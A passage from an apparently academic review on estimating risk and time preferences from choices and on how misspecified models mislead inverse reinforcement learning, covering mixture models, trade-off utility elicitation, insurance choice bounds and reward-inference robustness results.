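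A noisy type may mean that the mixture is missing a theory. In a 2026 working paper, Moghaddasi Kelishomi and colleagues find that the noise parameter in a fitted model partly measures how badly the model suits the person, even when the person's choices are consistent with some stable preference. A relationship they estimated on three studies predicted the amount of noise in a separate representative sample. The CARA person above is an extreme case, since a single CRRA model makes perfectly consistent answers look almost random. In Lausanne, the expected-utility type was the hardest to predict. Some of those students may have been careless expected-utility maximizers, and others may have followed a rule that the mixture didn't include.

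### Prospect theory, retested

Harrison and Swarthout asked whether people treat a loss in an experiment as a loss. They had 177 undergraduates and 94 MBA students at Georgia State University each make 100 choices between two gambles for real money. Some gambles involved losses, which came out of a sum the students had received beforehand. Prospect theory suits people who treat money taken from that sum as a loss, while expected utility and rank-dependent utility suit those who consider only the total they will take home.

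Different ways of comparing the theories gave conflicting results for the undergraduates. Rank-dependent utility had a higher log-likelihood than prospect theory when each was fitted to all the students together (−10,456 against −10,936). But prospect theory predicted more choices correctly (76% against 73%), and two tests that compare the theories choice by choice also favoured it. Prospect theory must therefore have assigned very low probabilities to some of the choices it got wrong. A choice-level mixture of the two theories attributed 66% of choices to rank-dependent utility. When Harrison and Swarthout classified the students one at a time, almost all of them followed expected utility or rank-dependent utility, and most followed rank-dependent utility.

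They conclude that the majority of their subjects saw through the framing, and call this devastating for prospect theory. The individual classifications are weaker evidence than this conclusion suggests, because they classified someone as a prospect-theory type only if that theory fitted significantly better than its rivals. Among the undergraduates for whom prospect theory fitted better than rank-dependent utility, the average p-value was well above 10%. With 100 answers per person, a rule like this will miss many people who follow prospect theory.

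The theories also had different noise rules. Harrison and Swarthout used contextual noise for expected utility and rank-dependent utility, but considered it theoretically inappropriate for prospect theory. For the undergraduates, prospect theory's shortfall in log-likelihood was about 0.03 points per choice. Among the Ioannina students, switching rank-dependent utility from contextual to Fechnerian noise lowered its log-likelihood by about the same amount. The two experiments are too different for an exact comparison, but part of the shortfall could be due to the difference in noise rules.

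Prospect theory also did better when the students paid for losses out of money they had earned in the experiment than when the experimenter had given them the money. Many of the low estimates of loss aversion come from experiments in which subjects paid for losses with money they had been given, so the source of the money may have affected those estimates too.

### Does a wrong label matter?

If two theories imply nearly the same choices, confusing them does little harm. Bland (2019), in *Measuring and Comparing Two Kinds of Rationalizable Opportunity Cost in Mixture Models*, proposes comparing how much worse off people would be if they had to act on the wrong theory with how much they lose because their choices are noisy. If they lose more from noise, the two theories have similar implications for welfare, whatever their shares in the mixture.

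Acting on the wrong theory can make someone better off. Suppose a person values money in proportion to its amount and can have either one dollar for sure or a 25% chance of two dollars. The sure dollar is worth 50 cents more than the gamble. If the person gives the 25% chance a weight of only 0.1, the difference appears to be 80 cents. With the same amount of noise in their choices, they will take the sure dollar more often.

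Bland applied the method to the York data and estimated that only about 3% of the students followed expected utility, compared with Conte and colleagues' 20%. Bland's model differed mainly in letting the amount of noise vary between students, leaving out purely random slips, and drawing everyone's parameters from one distribution regardless of type. When the model also allowed students to switch theories between choices, the share rose to 32%. Estimates for the same 53 people range from 3% to 41%, so basing a policy on any one of them would be unwise.

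Monroe measured the effect of wrong labels in dollars, using the fitted theories to calculate how much simulated people gained from a series of insurance decisions. The true gain for rank-dependent people averaged about $28. Estimates based on 80 answers were too low by an average of $4.40 for those labelled correctly and $10.09 for those labelled as expected-utility maximizers.

Fitting rank-dependent utility, the more general theory, to everyone would often have been better than classifying people first. This reduced the average error for rank-dependent people from $7.91 to $5.30, and raised it for expected-utility people from $0.99 to $1.61. Classifying first would be better only if more than about 81% of the population maximized expected utility. These errors were calculated by treating probability weighting as part of what is good for a person. An analyst who considers it a mistake would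 measure the gains differently.

### Designs that can separate theories

The value of a question depends on how strongly the theories disagree about it. Suppose expected utility is true and the parameters of both theories are known. Starting from even odds, the average number of answers needed to reach odds of 99 to 1 is roughly:

| Probability of an answer under expected utility | Probability under the rival theory | Answers needed |
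|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 230 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 56 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 3 |

A few well-chosen questions can thus separate theories better than a long list of ordinary ones, but the best questions depend on the person. For any pair of gambles where neither is plainly better, some degree of risk aversion makes an expected-utility maximizer indifferent, and that person's answer then reveals almost nothing about the theory. Harrison and Swarthout therefore varied how much the riskier gamble raised the chance of the top prize for each percentage point it added to the chance of the lowest. Someone who is indifferent at one rate will have a clear preference at another.

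Before accepting a second type, an analyst should also check whether it is still needed when the first type has a more flexible formula. A single type with expo-power utility, the hybrid of CRRA and CARA, correctly predicts all four of the CARA person's answers, so the second type is no longer needed. But as each theory becomes able to fit more patterns, the theories overlap more, and it takes more answers to tell them apart. For someone whose probability weights are nearly linear, no experiment of feasible length will determine which label is correct.

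Predicting new answers is a stronger test than fitting old ones, but the new questions have to be of a different kind. If the analyst held back some of the CARA person's answers to the original four questions, the false two-type model would predict them about as well as it fits the rest. A choice between a sure 117.50 euros and a coin flip for 140 or 100 euros would show that the model is wrong. The flip is worth about 119.60 euros to the type with a ρ of 0.24 and about 118.80 to the type with a ρ of 0.72, so both would choose it. The CARA person values the flip at 116 euros and would take the sure amount every time.

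## How far can an analyst avoid assuming a functional form?

The false second type in the last example appeared because the analyst assumed a CRRA curve for a person whose curve was CARA. An analyst who doesn't know the right curve can ask questions whose answers trace it out point by point.

### Equal steps of utility

In *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, Wakker and Deneffe (1996) proposed the trade-off method for measuring utility when people misjudge or distort probabilities. Suppose a coin flip pays 20 euros on heads and 10 on tails. The experimenter cuts the tails payment to zero and asks how much heads would have to pay to make up for it. If the person says 35, the experimenter repeats the question, starting from a coin flip that pays 35 on heads and 10 on tails.

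Let w be the weight the person gives to heads, the better outcome. If x₀ is the starting amount and x₁ the first answer, indifference means

w·u(x₁) + (1 − w)·u(0) = w·u(x₀) + (1 − w)·u(10)

and therefore

u(x₁) − u(x₀) = [(1 − w)/w] × [u(10) − u(0)]

The coin and the 10 euros never change, so the right-hand side is the same in every question. The utility of each answer therefore exceeds that of the previous answer by the same amount, whatever w is. The amount on heads must always be the better outcome, because the weights in rank-dependent utility depend on rank.

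Three people from earlier examples all value a coin flip for 40 euros or nothing at 16 euros. Their answers to the chain would be:

| | Straight line, weight 0.4 | CRRA, ρ = 0.24 | CARA, a = 0.0206 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | €20 | €20 | €20 |
| First answer | €35 | €37 | €36 |
| Second answer | €50 | €56 | €60 |
| Third answer | €65 | €77 | €110 |
| Fourth answer | €80 | €100 | no amount is enough |

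Equal gaps between the answers mean that utility is linear, and widening gaps mean that it is concave. The person with CARA utility eventually has no answer to give, because that utility function has an upper bound.

The experimenter doesn't need to know the probability. Wakker and Deneffe point out that the coin toss could be replaced by an event such as the success of an operation, or just the word "probably", as long as the person treats it the same way in every question. They used the method for both money and years of life. People were more risk averse about years of life, but the two utility curves were similarly curved, so the extra risk aversion apparently came from larger departures from expected utility.

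### Linking gains to losses

A chain of gains and a chain of losses each have their own unit of utility, so the trade-off method alone cannot compare the utility of a loss with that of a gain. Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and Paraschiv (2007) showed how to connect the two units in *Loss Aversion Under Prospect Theory*.

The experimenters first used short trade-off chains to find the probability that each student weighted as one half. The median was 60% for gains and 59% for losses. With this probability, they could ask a single question to find the amount whose utility was halfway between those of any two other amounts. Starting from a loss of 100,000 francs, about a year's income for these students, they repeatedly halved the utility to trace the curve for losses.

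The next three questions connect a loss L to a gain. Losses are negative amounts here, and U includes any loss aversion.

- Which larger loss K makes an even chance of K or nothing as bad as losing L for sure? This gives w⁻(½)U(K) = U(L).
- Which gain H makes an even chance of H or K as good as nothing? This gives w⁺(½)U(H) = −w⁻(½)U(K).
- Which sure gain G is as good as an even chance of H or nothing? This gives U(G) = w⁺(½)U(H).

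Together they imply U(G) = −U(L), and both weights have dropped out. Halving the utility of G then traces the curve for gains.

The subjects were 48 economics students in France, and their choices were hypothetical. For 26 of them, utility was concave for gains and convex for losses, as prospect theory predicts. The median gain was about 1.9 times the size of the loss it matched. But the researchers still had to decide how to turn the curves into a coefficient, and they tried five published definitions:

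| Loss-aversion coefficient | Median | Students classified as loss averse |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of a loss ÷ utility of an equal gain | 1.69 | 39 |
| Slope at a loss ÷ slope at an equal gain | 1.48 | 30 |
| Slope just below zero ÷ slope just above | 2.54 | 35 |
| Lowest utility per franc lost ÷ highest per franc gained | 0.74 | 15 |
| Flattest slope for losses ÷ steepest slope for gains | 0.43 | 13 |

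The last two definitions are very strict because they compare the mildest loss with the most valuable gain. Their median coefficients are below 1, yet only one or two students were the opposite of loss averse by these definitions. By the other definitions, most students were loss averse, although the coefficient varied a lot.

Analysts commonly require utility to be equally curved for gains and losses. Imposing this on the students' data would hardly have changed the median coefficients, but it would have misclassified 16 of the 48 students under the first definition.

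### What it costs

Abdellaoui and colleagues needed 27 points of indifference for each student's curves. They found each point with five to seven choices, so each student made about 140 choices. Sessions were personal interviews of about an hour.

Each answer is used to set later questions, so errors carry forward. Suppose a student has straight-line utility, but an error in the first stage leads the experimenter to use a probability that the student weights at 0.55 instead of 0.5. Every amount that should be halfway is then 55% of the way up, and the student's utility looks like a power curve with an exponent of 1.16. Abdellaoui and colleagues cite two studies of similar methods in which such errors made little difference. Their own data suggest that the problem is worse near zero, where the halving ends. The coefficient based on slopes around zero averaged 8.27, far above its median, and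 reached 71 for one student.

The method assumes no particular utility curve, but its three linking questions still rely on gain–loss separability. The person in the earlier example has linear utility and gives each side of a coin flip a weight of 0.5, except in mixed gambles, where the loss gets 0.55 and the gain 0.45. For a loss of 10 euros, this person's answers are K = 20, H = 24.44 and G = 12.22. The method therefore gives a loss-aversion coefficient of 1.22, the same wrong value as before.

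One of the researchers' own checks suggests a problem of this kind. They paired gains and losses with matching utility to make four gambles, and asked what chance of winning would make each gamble exactly as attractive as getting nothing. Under prospect theory, the answer should be the same for every pair. The median answers ranged from 52% for the smallest amounts to 64% for the largest, and the differences were statistically significant.

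A formula smooths out errors. Power curves fitted the students' answers very well, and exponential and expo-power curves did about equally well. Parameter-free measurement can therefore justify using a formula, but only over the range of amounts of money the experiment covered.

### A free curve with a restricted shape

An analyst can also keep ordinary choices between gambles and drop only the formula for utility. Chen and Liu assume that utility rises with money, never gets steeper, and never exceeds a preset slope. They estimate the utility of each prize as a separate number, with the assumptions written as inequalities between those numbers. Expected utility is a weighted sum of the numbers, so finding the maximum-likelihood estimate is a convex problem, which computers can solve reliably. Chen and Liu also calculate how far the estimate is likely to be from the true curve after a given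 number of answers, if the questions meet certain conditions. They tested the method on a simulated decision-maker.

The method still makes substantial assumptions. It does not allow the utility curve to steepen, which rules out risk seeking, so it cannot test whether people are risk averse. It also assumes expected utility. The person with straight-line utility and a weight of 0.4 values any coin flip between a prize and nothing at 40% of the prize. If the experiment contains only such questions, a free curve will fit the answers perfectly by giving 16 euros half the utility of 40 euros and 6.40 euros a quarter, and the analyst will report a concave curve for someone whose utility is straight.

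Chen and Liu also assume the logit rule. *Recovering utility* (2023) studies when choices reveal a utility function under much weaker assumptions about noise. The main one is that people choose the option they prefer more often than the other, by some minimum margin.

### Bounds instead of one number

Studies of insurance usually assume that customers compared every policy on offer. If some customers never considered the cheapest policy, their choices make them look more cautious than they are. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues, 2021) weakened this assumption in a study of 111,890 American households that bought car insurance. They could choose a deductible (the part of a claim they pay themselves) of $100, $200, $250, $500 or $1,000.

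The analysis assumes only that each household considered at least three of the five deductibles. A household can then have overlooked at most two that it would have preferred, so its choice must be among its three favourites. The share of households choosing a given deductible therefore cannot exceed the share that ranks it in the top three. Similar inequalities hold for groups of deductibles. Any distribution of risk aversion that satisfies all of these inequalities could be the true one, so the analysis yields a range of estimates.

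The researchers expressed average risk aversion as the amount a household would pay, beyond the expected loss of $100, to avoid a 10% chance of losing $1,000:

| Assumption about which deductibles households considered | 95% interval for the amount |
|---|---|
| At least three, selected in any way | $62–307 |
| A random set, with every deductible equally likely | $115–117 |
| A random set, with a separate probability for each deductible | $211–216 |

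For comparison, Cohen and Einav's earlier study of Israeli car insurance implies $267. The narrow intervals in the table depend on assumptions about attention that are only partly testable with the data. Without those assumptions, the choices are compatible with much lower risk aversion, and with at least a quarter of households being practically risk neutral.

There is good evidence that many households didn't consider every deductible. Moving from a $100 to a $200 deductible saved as much in premiums as moving from $200 to $250, although it raised the household's cost per claim by twice as much. Almost any household that found the first move worthwhile should therefore have made the second too. Yet 15.2% chose the $200 deductible, more than chose $100 and $250 combined. If the number of options a household considers is unrelated to its risk aversion, at least 76% of households must have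 overlooked some options.

These bounds still depend on assumed functional forms. Barseghyan and colleagues assumed expected utility with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), and a flexible but specific distribution of risk aversion that excludes risk seekers, so average risk aversion could not have come out negative. When they added noise with a standard deviation of half the average price gap between neighbouring deductibles, the bounds no longer ruled out that every household was risk neutral.

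The alternative is to model how people come to consider an option. *Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration* (Barseghyan, Molinari and Thirkettle, 2019) does this with data on car and home insurance. The result is a single estimate of the distribution of risk aversion, in which households are strongly risk averse on average. This estimate is more precise, but its accuracy depends on how well the model describes attention.

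### Inconsistent person or wrong formula?

When a formula fits someone's choices badly, the person may be inconsistent or the formula may be wrong. *Parametric Recoverability of Preferences* (Halevy, Persitz and Zrill, 2018) separates these two causes in the choices of people who repeatedly divide a budget at different prices.

Suppose someone buys bundle A when they could have afforded B, and later buys B when A would have cost less. No utility function in which more is better can explain both choices. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a person's choices contain no such contradiction, including indirect ones that run through several bundles, then some continuous, increasing and concave utility function explains all of them. If a particular functional form doesn't fit such choices, the misfit therefore comes from the form rather than from inconsistency in the choices.

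For people who do contradict themselves, Hal Varian's index measures by how much an analyst would have to shrink their budgets to make the contradictions disappear. Halevy and colleagues measure the misfit of a formula in the same units. If a person spends 100 euros on a bundle, and the formula implies that they could have bought something equally good for 92, the misfit for that choice is 8%. They prove that the smallest total misfit any utility function can achieve equals Varian's index. The total for a particular formula therefore splits into two parts:

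total misfit = inconsistency + misspecification

In slides on the work, Halevy and colleagues apply this to 47 of the people in Choi and colleagues' experiment, using the model with a curvature and a kink parameter. Two of them show why the split is useful:

| | Total misfit | Inconsistency | Misspecification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject 320 | 13.2% | 0 | 13.2% |
| Subject 209 | 5.6% | 2.9% | 2.7% |

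Subject 320's choices were perfectly consistent, but the formula was wrong, so an analyst who looked only at fit would mistakenly judge this subject to be the more erratic person. Only 12 of the 47 subjects were consistent throughout.

The split also lets an analyst measure how much misspecification a simpler theory adds. In a 2013 draft, Halevy and colleagues found that restricting the model to expected utility raised misspecification by less than 10% for about a third of the subjects.

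Inconsistency in this sense doesn't capture all noise, however. A slip that contradicts none of the person's other choices is counted as an error in the formula, and many slips will go undetected in an experiment with few budgets. The method also needs choices from linear budgets, as *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019) points out, although a cruder version that treats every conflict as equally serious can be used with other menus.

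Minimizing this misfit also produces different parameters from the usual method, which minimizes the distance between the predicted and the chosen bundle. To compare the two methods, Halevy and colleagues had 203 students divide 22 budgets, then make nine choices for which the two sets of parameters gave different predictions. The new method predicted correctly 54% of the time, which is better than chance, but the usual method predicted better for many of the choices.

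### Would the formula have fitted anything?

A good fit is weak support for a theory that could have fitted almost any answers. In *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020) measure a theory's flexibility by fitting it to randomly generated datasets that satisfy only basic conditions, such as that people prefer more money to less. A theory that fits nearly all of them well is not restrictive. The score is the theory's average error on these datasets divided by that of a simple baseline, so 0 means the theory fits them all exactly and 1 means it does no better than the baseline.

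Suppose, for example, that the data are one person's certainty equivalents for two coin flips, one for 40 euros or nothing and one for 4,000 euros or nothing. Each hypothetical person values each flip at a random fraction of its prize, with every fraction between 0 and 1 equally likely. The baseline is risk neutrality, which predicts half the prize for both flips and has an average squared error of 1/12. CRRA can produce any fraction, but it has to be the same for both flips. Its best fit is the average of the person's two fractions, which has an average squared error of 1/24, so its score is 0.5.

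Adding a probability weight to CRRA leaves the score at 0.5, because the model still predicts the same fraction for both flips despite the extra parameter. A utility curve that only has to rise with money fits almost every pair of answers, so its score is close to zero. If such a curve fitted a real person's two answers, we would learn almost nothing, whereas an equally good fit for CRRA would be some evidence in its favour.

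Counting parameters is a poor guide to flexibility in realistic cases too. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) cites scores from 0.28 to 0.92 for versions of prospect theory and disappointment aversion, and the scores differ greatly between versions with the same number of parameters. Taking into account the parameter values found in earlier research raised the restrictiveness of cumulative prospect theory by 0.816 on the paper's own scale, which also has a maximum of 1. Prospect theory's formula alone therefore rules out little, and most of its predictive content comes from the values researchers give its parameters.

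The score depends on how the analyst generates the hypothetical data. The analyst also has to read it together with the theory's fit to real data, because a restrictive theory can be wrong.

### What still requires a formula

The methods above allow some conclusions without a formula for the utility or discount curve, though most need other assumptions:

| Conclusion | Formula for the curve? | Other assumptions |
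|---|---|---|
| A person's choices contradict each other | no | more is better |
| One person is more cautious than another on the same list | no | noise does not explain the difference |
| Utility is concave over the sums tested | no | rank-dependent utility or prospect theory |
| A loss outweighs an equal gain | no | gain–loss separability, and a definition of loss aversion |
| What a gamble with larger prizes is worth | yes | a theory of risk |
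| What a payment after a longer delay is worth | yes | a theory of discounting |

The third conclusion can also come from choices between a gamble and a mean-preserving spread of it, if the person maximizes expected utility.

The last two rows require a formula however good the data are. Suppose an analyst knows that the CRRA person maximizes expected utility, and knows their exact utility curve up to 100 euros. If the analyst assumes only that the rest of the curve never falls and never gets steeper, the person's certainty equivalent for a coin flip between 1,000 euros and nothing could be anywhere from 40 to 484 euros. Assuming CRRA narrows this to 400 euros, because it assumes that the curve follows the same formula above 100 euros as below.

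The range is even wider for delays. If a person with linear utility is indifferent between 100 euros now and 120 in a year, 100 euros in five years could be worth anywhere from 0 to 83 euros today, as long as further delay never makes money more valuable. The exponential, hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic functions that fitted this person earlier give values of 40, 50 and 61 euros respectively.

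## What happens when goals are inferred from behaviour with the wrong model?

In most of the experiments so far, someone set the questions and each answer was separate from the others. Inferring goals from everyday behaviour is harder because each action also changes which choices come next. Someone who turns left at a junction may like the street on the left, or may want something three streets further on.

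Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that infers goals from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives a number to each possible outcome, and an algorithm learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the actions and works back to the reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced it in 2000. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is its largest application so far, which estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved route quality by 16–24%.

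If the aim is only to imitate someone, a wrong reward function that leads to the right actions is good enough. The problems described below matter mainly when the aim is to learn what the person wants.

### From rewards to actions

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ (gamma), which is the weight on reward one step from now relative to reward now. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Let Q\*(s, a) be the long-run value of taking action a in state s and choosing perfectly ever after:

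Q\*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × expected value of [max over a′ of Q\*(s′, a′)]

Most algorithms assume one of three links between reward and action. Under optimality, the agent always takes an action with the highest Q\*. Under Boltzmann rationality,

P(a in state s) = exp[μQ\*(s, a)] / sum over a′ of exp[μQ\*(s, a′)]

This is the logit rule with long-run value in place of the value of a gamble, and μ still sets how sharply choice responds to value.

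Under maximum causal entropy, the agent maximizes reward plus a bonus for keeping its actions random. The choice probabilities have the same logit form, but the maximum in the formula for Q\* becomes (1/μ) log[sum over a′ of exp(μQ(s′, a′))]. Suppose the next state offers two actions worth 10 each and μ is 1. A Boltzmann agent values that state at 10 and a maximum-entropy agent at 10.69, so the maximum-entropy agent favours states with more options. Rawat and Rust show that economists who study sequences of decisions had already derived closely related equations in a different way. In the economists' models, each action's value includes a random shock, and a state with more actions offers more chances of a good one.

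### The donut store and the café

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a hypothetical agent, Alice, who discounts hyperbolically and doesn't foresee that her preferences will change. She takes the shortest path towards a vegetarian café but goes into a donut store on the way.

Suppose donuts are worth 6 to her and the café 10, and a reward d steps away is weighted by 1/(1 + d). The café is eight steps from her starting point, the donut store on the way is six, and another branch, in a different direction, is five. At the start, the café is worth 10/9 = 1.11, the other branch 1.00 and the donut store on the way 0.86, so she heads for the café. When she reaches the door of the donut store on the way, donuts are worth 6 and the café, now two steps away, is worth 3.33.

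Without hyperbolic discounting, neither a preference for donuts nor a preference for the café explains Alice's walk. If she had wanted donuts, she would have gone to the nearer branch, and if she had wanted the café, she would have kept walking. An observer who assumes noisy optimal choice therefore has to conclude that she is very erratic.

Evans and colleagues constructed three episodes in which the same agent ends up at a donut store twice and at a café once. A model without time inconsistency wrongly inferred that the agent prefers donuts and treated the café visit as noise. Their model, which allows for hyperbolic discounting, gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café. Of 50 people who saw the same episodes, 54% also judged that the agent prefers the café.

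Both figures are close to even odds, and with 50 people, 54% is statistically indistinguishable from half. The 0.59 also depends on the analyst's prior probability of heavy noise, and rises if that probability is lower. The example is therefore better evidence that the assumed model can reverse the inference than that the richer model is right. Evans and colleagues tested the richer model against human judgement because an imaginary agent has no real preference to check.

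The model can also allow for false beliefs, which adds further explanations for the same behaviour. In the café visit, the agent takes a longer route that avoids the tempting store. The agent may have known they would be tempted and planned around it. But if the route also leads to a noodle shop, the agent may simply have wanted noodles and not known that the shop had closed.

### Which errors does each model tolerate?

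Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out general conditions under which an observer with the wrong model still infers an acceptable reward function. They treat a behavioural model as a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. Let f be the observer's model, g the process that produces the behaviour, and R\* the true reward function. With unlimited data, the observer infers a reward function R for which f(R) = g(R\*).

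The definition also needs a standard for when two reward functions are close enough to count as equivalent. Given such a standard, f is robust to misspecification with g if all of these hold:

- Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), R₁ and R₂ are equivalent.
- Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), R₁ and R₂ are equivalent, so the observer would have been right if the model were correct.
- Every policy that g can produce is one that f can produce too.
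- f and g are not the same function.

The third condition means that the wrong model always fits perfectly, so no test of fit will reveal the problem. The model can be econometrically misspecified without being statistically misspecified, in the terms Andrews and colleagues used for economic models.

Skalse and Abate judge an inferred reward function by two standards. The weaker one requires it to have the same optimal policies as the true reward function in the environment where the observer watched the agent. The stricter one requires the two functions to rank all policies in the same order.

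| Assumed model | Errors tolerated if only the best policies must match | Errors tolerated if the whole ranking must match |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | none | none; fails even if the model is correct |
| Boltzmann rationality | any, if the agent takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | a wrong μ only |
| Maximum causal entropy | no simple description | a wrong weight on randomness only |

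The amount of noise is harmless because, as with choices between gambles, a wrong μ only rescales the inferred values, which changes no ranking.

The shape of the noise matters for the stricter standard. Suppose an agent has three options and takes the best one 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, whatever they are worth. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality with μ = 1 will correctly identify the best option but will infer that both of the others are worse by log 8, or about 2.1. One of them may be nearly as good as the best and the other disastrous. If the best option disappears, a machine acting on the inferred reward will rank the remaining two equally.

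Alice does not meet even the weaker standard, Boltzmann rationality. At the door of the donut store, she is most likely to go in, although a patient observer would judge that walking on brings more reward. Boltzmann rationality allows many kinds of random error, but not a systematic error that makes a worse action the most likely one.

### The wrong discount factor, or the wrong world

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor, even under the weaker standard. Skalse and Abate explain why with the example of an agent who can go straight to a destination or stop once on the way.

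Suppose the direct route gives a reward of 1, the detour gives none, and the agent's discount factor is 0.90, but the observer assumes it is 0.95. The observer could infer a reward of 95 for the first leg of the detour and −100 for the second, which would fit the behaviour perfectly. With a discount factor of 0.95, the detour would still be worth nothing, since 95 − 0.95 × 100 = 0. But with the agent's real discount factor, it would be worth 95 − 0.90 × 100 = 5, compared with 1 for the direct route, so an agent maximising the inferred reward would take the detour.

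Using a discount factor of 0.95 throughout doesn't restore the guarantee. The true reward could be −90 on the first leg and 100 on the second, which has a total discounted value of 0 for the agent but 5 at a discount factor of 0.95.

Potential shaping moves reward between one step and the next by adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state. It never changes the ranking of policies for an agent with discount factor γ, but it can change it for an agent with a different discount factor.

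A wrong picture of the environment causes similar trouble. Imagine someone walking on ice, where a step to the right lands them directly right, up and to the right, or down and to the right with equal probability. Here are two reward functions:

| Movement | First reward function | Second reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Directly right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Directly left | −1 | 1 |
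| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Directly up or down | 0 | 0 |

On ice, a step to the right is worth 1 on average under both reward functions, because (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1, and a step to the left is worth −1. A walker with either reward function will therefore behave the same way. On dry ground, where every step lands where the walker aims it, one reward function favours going right and the other favours going left. An observer who doesn't know about the ice could therefore infer the opposite of the walker's true preference.

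Even an observer with the correct model cannot guarantee that the inferred reward will apply in an environment where actions have different effects. Economists have the same problem when they estimate preferences from choices over one range of prizes and apply the estimate to another.

### How small an error is enough?

The 2023 analysis treats two reward functions as either equivalent or not, so it cannot distinguish a small error from a large one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, instead measured the distance between reward functions. This distance is 0 if the two functions rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are nearly unrelated. If the distance is small, pursuing one reward function instead of the other loses little, even in the worst case.

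They proved that if the assumed discount factor or the assumed effects of actions are wrong at all, the standard models cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5. A wrong μ remains harmless. Even economists who specialize in measuring discount rates get widely varying estimates, as with the Danes and the Sydney students, so observers can hardly count on knowing the right rate.

Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as damaging. If two actions differ in value by 0.01 and μ is 1, a Boltzmann agent takes the better one 50.25% of the time. If the observed rate is half a percentage point lower, the worse action looks better. Ruling out tiny reward functions doesn't help, because a reward function can contain large amounts that cancel, like the 95 and −100 above, and only a tiny part that affects choice. Skalse and Abate show that, for any model in which policies vary continuously with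 rewards, no limit on the error in behaviour, however tight, guarantees a distance below 1.

These are worst-case results, and a single contrived pair of reward functions is enough to break a guarantee. Few people would find a reward of 95 for walking to a corner and a penalty of 100 for walking on realistic. Some of the counterexamples no longer apply if the observer knows that the true reward has a restricted form. For instance, if only one particular step is rewarded, the discount factor no longer affects which policy is best. The near-tie is also less worrying if the analyst reports a margin of error, which will show that the data barely favour either action. But the theorems do show that the model's approximate accuracy is not enough to rely on by itself.

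More favourable results need stronger assumptions. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies experts who are slightly mistaken about their goal. If a reward function close to the true one explains the expert's behaviour in every environment considered, the learned reward carries over about as well as the expert's own performance does. Someone like Alice may not satisfy this assumption, because the reward that explains her choices depends on how near the temptations are. Skalse and Abate left open whether a result like theirs on discount factors holds for hyperbolic discounters.

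Better models of behaviour seem to help in practice. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of human bias led to large errors in the inferred reward, while less wrong models led to smaller errors.

### Options nobody considered

An observer can also be wrong about what the agent was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because they never notice the cheaper, bigger pack beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging.

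Suppose the robot starts with even odds that the shopper cares about peanuts or about packaging, that the preferred pack is better by 1 either way, and that μ is 2. If the shopper could choose either pack, a peanut lover would pick the flashy one 12% of the time and a packaging lover 88% of the time, so after seeing the shopper buy it, the robot becomes 88% sure that the shopper likes packaging. If the shopper saw only the flashy pack, the odds should stay even. Barseghyan and colleagues found the same problem in car insurance, where households that overlooked cheap policies appeared more cautious than they were.

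Freedman and colleagues simulated the problem in small grid worlds, where a simulated person demonstrates a route to a robot. They measured regret, the reward that the robot loses by assuming the wrong set of routes instead of the right one:

| Could the person choose the best route? | The robot's assumed set | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | too small | 0.04 |
| Yes | too large | −0.04 |
| Yes | partly overlaps | −0.001 |
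| No | too large | 0.23 |
| No | partly overlaps | 2.06 |

The negative numbers mean the wrong assumption helped slightly. The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the true set with the assumed one turns any loss into an equal gain if the person would demonstrate the same route from either set. In that case, expected regret is exactly zero when both arrangements are equally likely.

The last row is so much worse because the person's route can be the best one available to them but the worst of those the robot compares it with. The robot then learns the opposite of what the person wants. In one case, a person had to choose between two long routes through lava and took the slightly better one. The robot compared that route only with shorter, safer ones and inferred that the person liked both lava and long routes.

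The median regret was zero in every row, so most mistakes about the set did no harm and the averages reflect a few bad cases. Each row also comes from only 24 simulations with randomly drawn sets. Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming too many options, which makes the disastrous mistake in the last row less likely. That advice has limits, because in the peanuts example the robot's mistake was to assume too many options.

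### Wanting it, or failing to avoid it

Evans and colleagues could recover Alice's goal because they specified in advance how she might be irrational. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that without such assumptions, an observer cannot infer both a person's goals and their irrationality from behaviour, even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

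An agent can be modelled as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all the agent's skill and bias. The observer sees only the policy, p(R). For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner could ignore the reward and always produce the same policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

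The natural remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. They show that three absurd ones are close to the simplest possible:

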